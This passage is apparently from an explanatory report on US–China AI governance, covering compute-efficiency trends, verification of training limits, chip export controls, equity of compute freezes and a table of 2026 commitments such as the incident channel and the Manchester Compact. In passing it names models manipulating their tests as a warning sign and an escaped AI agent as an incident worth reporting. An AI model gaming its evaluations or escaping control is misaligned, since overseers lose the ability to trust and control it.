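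Better training methods will also let developers build forbidden systems with smaller training runs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. A limit on the size of training runs would have to become much stricter to keep the same systems out of reach.

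The political problem of verification may be harder than the technical one. At Copenhagen, China resisted outside review even of its emissions figures. AI inspectors might need access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Leicht accepts that verification is becoming technically possible but doubts that it can satisfy governments that are "highly paranoid". China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that China's record of cyber-espionage makes trust hard to establish. Chinese officials would have similar worries about American inspectors.

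Wagman (2026), who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that trust is unnecessary if verification is good enough to detect and deter cheating. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. Developers would slow or pause specified work if these signs showed that dangerous abilities were developing faster than safeguards.

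This proposal partly addresses the problem of the unknown threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Negotiators can agree on a line that both sides can see, even though they cannot discover where the real danger begins. The line might be in the wrong place, though, and much of the evidence that someone had crossed it would be in companies' private records.

### Could chips do what ozone trade limits did?

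A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade limits by joining, but American chip controls have a different purpose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to the ideas that governments can control AI by restricting hardware and that the United States should use its hold on key technologies against China. Bessent defended the controls while saying that American laboratories must keep their lead. The controls give China no reason to sign a safety agreement if they would remain in place afterward.

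Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal. This is closer to the ozone treaty's design, but the threat would have to disappear once China complied.

China can also retaliate. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still asking for shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). DuPont's foreign customers had no comparable leverage over the United States.

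The leverage may not last, either. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to build its own chips. Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace American suppliers, and once they do, a threat to withhold chips is less effective. Washington therefore has an incentive to bargain while China still needs American chips, although the apparent American lead makes it less inclined to.

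### Who has a right to catch up?

Suppose American developers have 100 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 20. If both freeze at current levels, the United States keeps a lead of 80 units. If both accept a limit of 20, the United States gives up 80 units and China gives up nothing. China could object to the freeze much as it objected to Kyoto's percentage targets.

Some American proposals would deliberately preserve the gap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. If Salib is right about what China will accept, Beijing would refuse such terms even if they made both countries safer.

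Limits on particular dangerous uses avoid some of this dispute. If both countries stop their models from helping people make pathogens, neither gives up much competitive advantage. A limit on general ability is far more divisive because the same ability supports research, business and war.

Poorer countries are easier to accommodate in an AI agreement than they were in climate talks. Exempting them would do little harm at first because few could train a frontier model, whereas their emissions were bound to matter as their economies grew. They are also more likely to demand access to AI than a right to build dangerous systems. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and were promised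 access to civilian nuclear technology.

Middle powers may be harder to satisfy. Leicht warns that the United States and China could see any proposal from one of them as a trick to help it catch up.

### What did governments agree in 2026?

By December 2026, the two powers had agreed to talk about AI but had published no limit on its development.

| Subject | Source of the commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
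| A US–China dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | Agreed and published by both |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Agreed and published by both |
| Slowing frontier development | Company leaders, September | Voluntary |
| "Joint guardrails" | President Trump, November | Announced without details |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | Announced without a published text |
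| Manchester Compact | Britain, November | Proposed |

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the incident channel and the dialogue, in which the two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes the same two steps in nearly identical words but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage requires anyone to slow down, share a model or accept an inspection.

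The channel is also modest. According to Yang, it was for the time being only an open line between Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts. Even so, a warning about an escaped AI agent could be useful to both countries, and neither would lose much by giving it.

Company leaders had gone further that month, at least in words. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" through action within companies, between companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the industry's competing incentives could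 make a slowdown unlikely. Wagman points out that the leaders of a race may have commercial reasons to want it slower, but thinks the recent warnings and incidents make it harder to suspect that motive here.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". Neither government published a text. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not present this as a joint commitment.

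The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. It would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why the two sides could reach it. Few generals want to hand such decisions to a machine, so each side could promise to keep humans involved without giving up an advantage it wanted.

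The United States and China kept competing wherever restraint would have required a major sacrifice. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

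Cooperation between researchers may survive such differences better than a deal between presidents. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that climate cooperation relied on top-level sponsorship and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term, whereas foundations and universities can support joint work on AI without top-level backing. Researchers can develop ways to test models or verify training, but they cannot make a government or a company use them.

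On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or weaken its terms.
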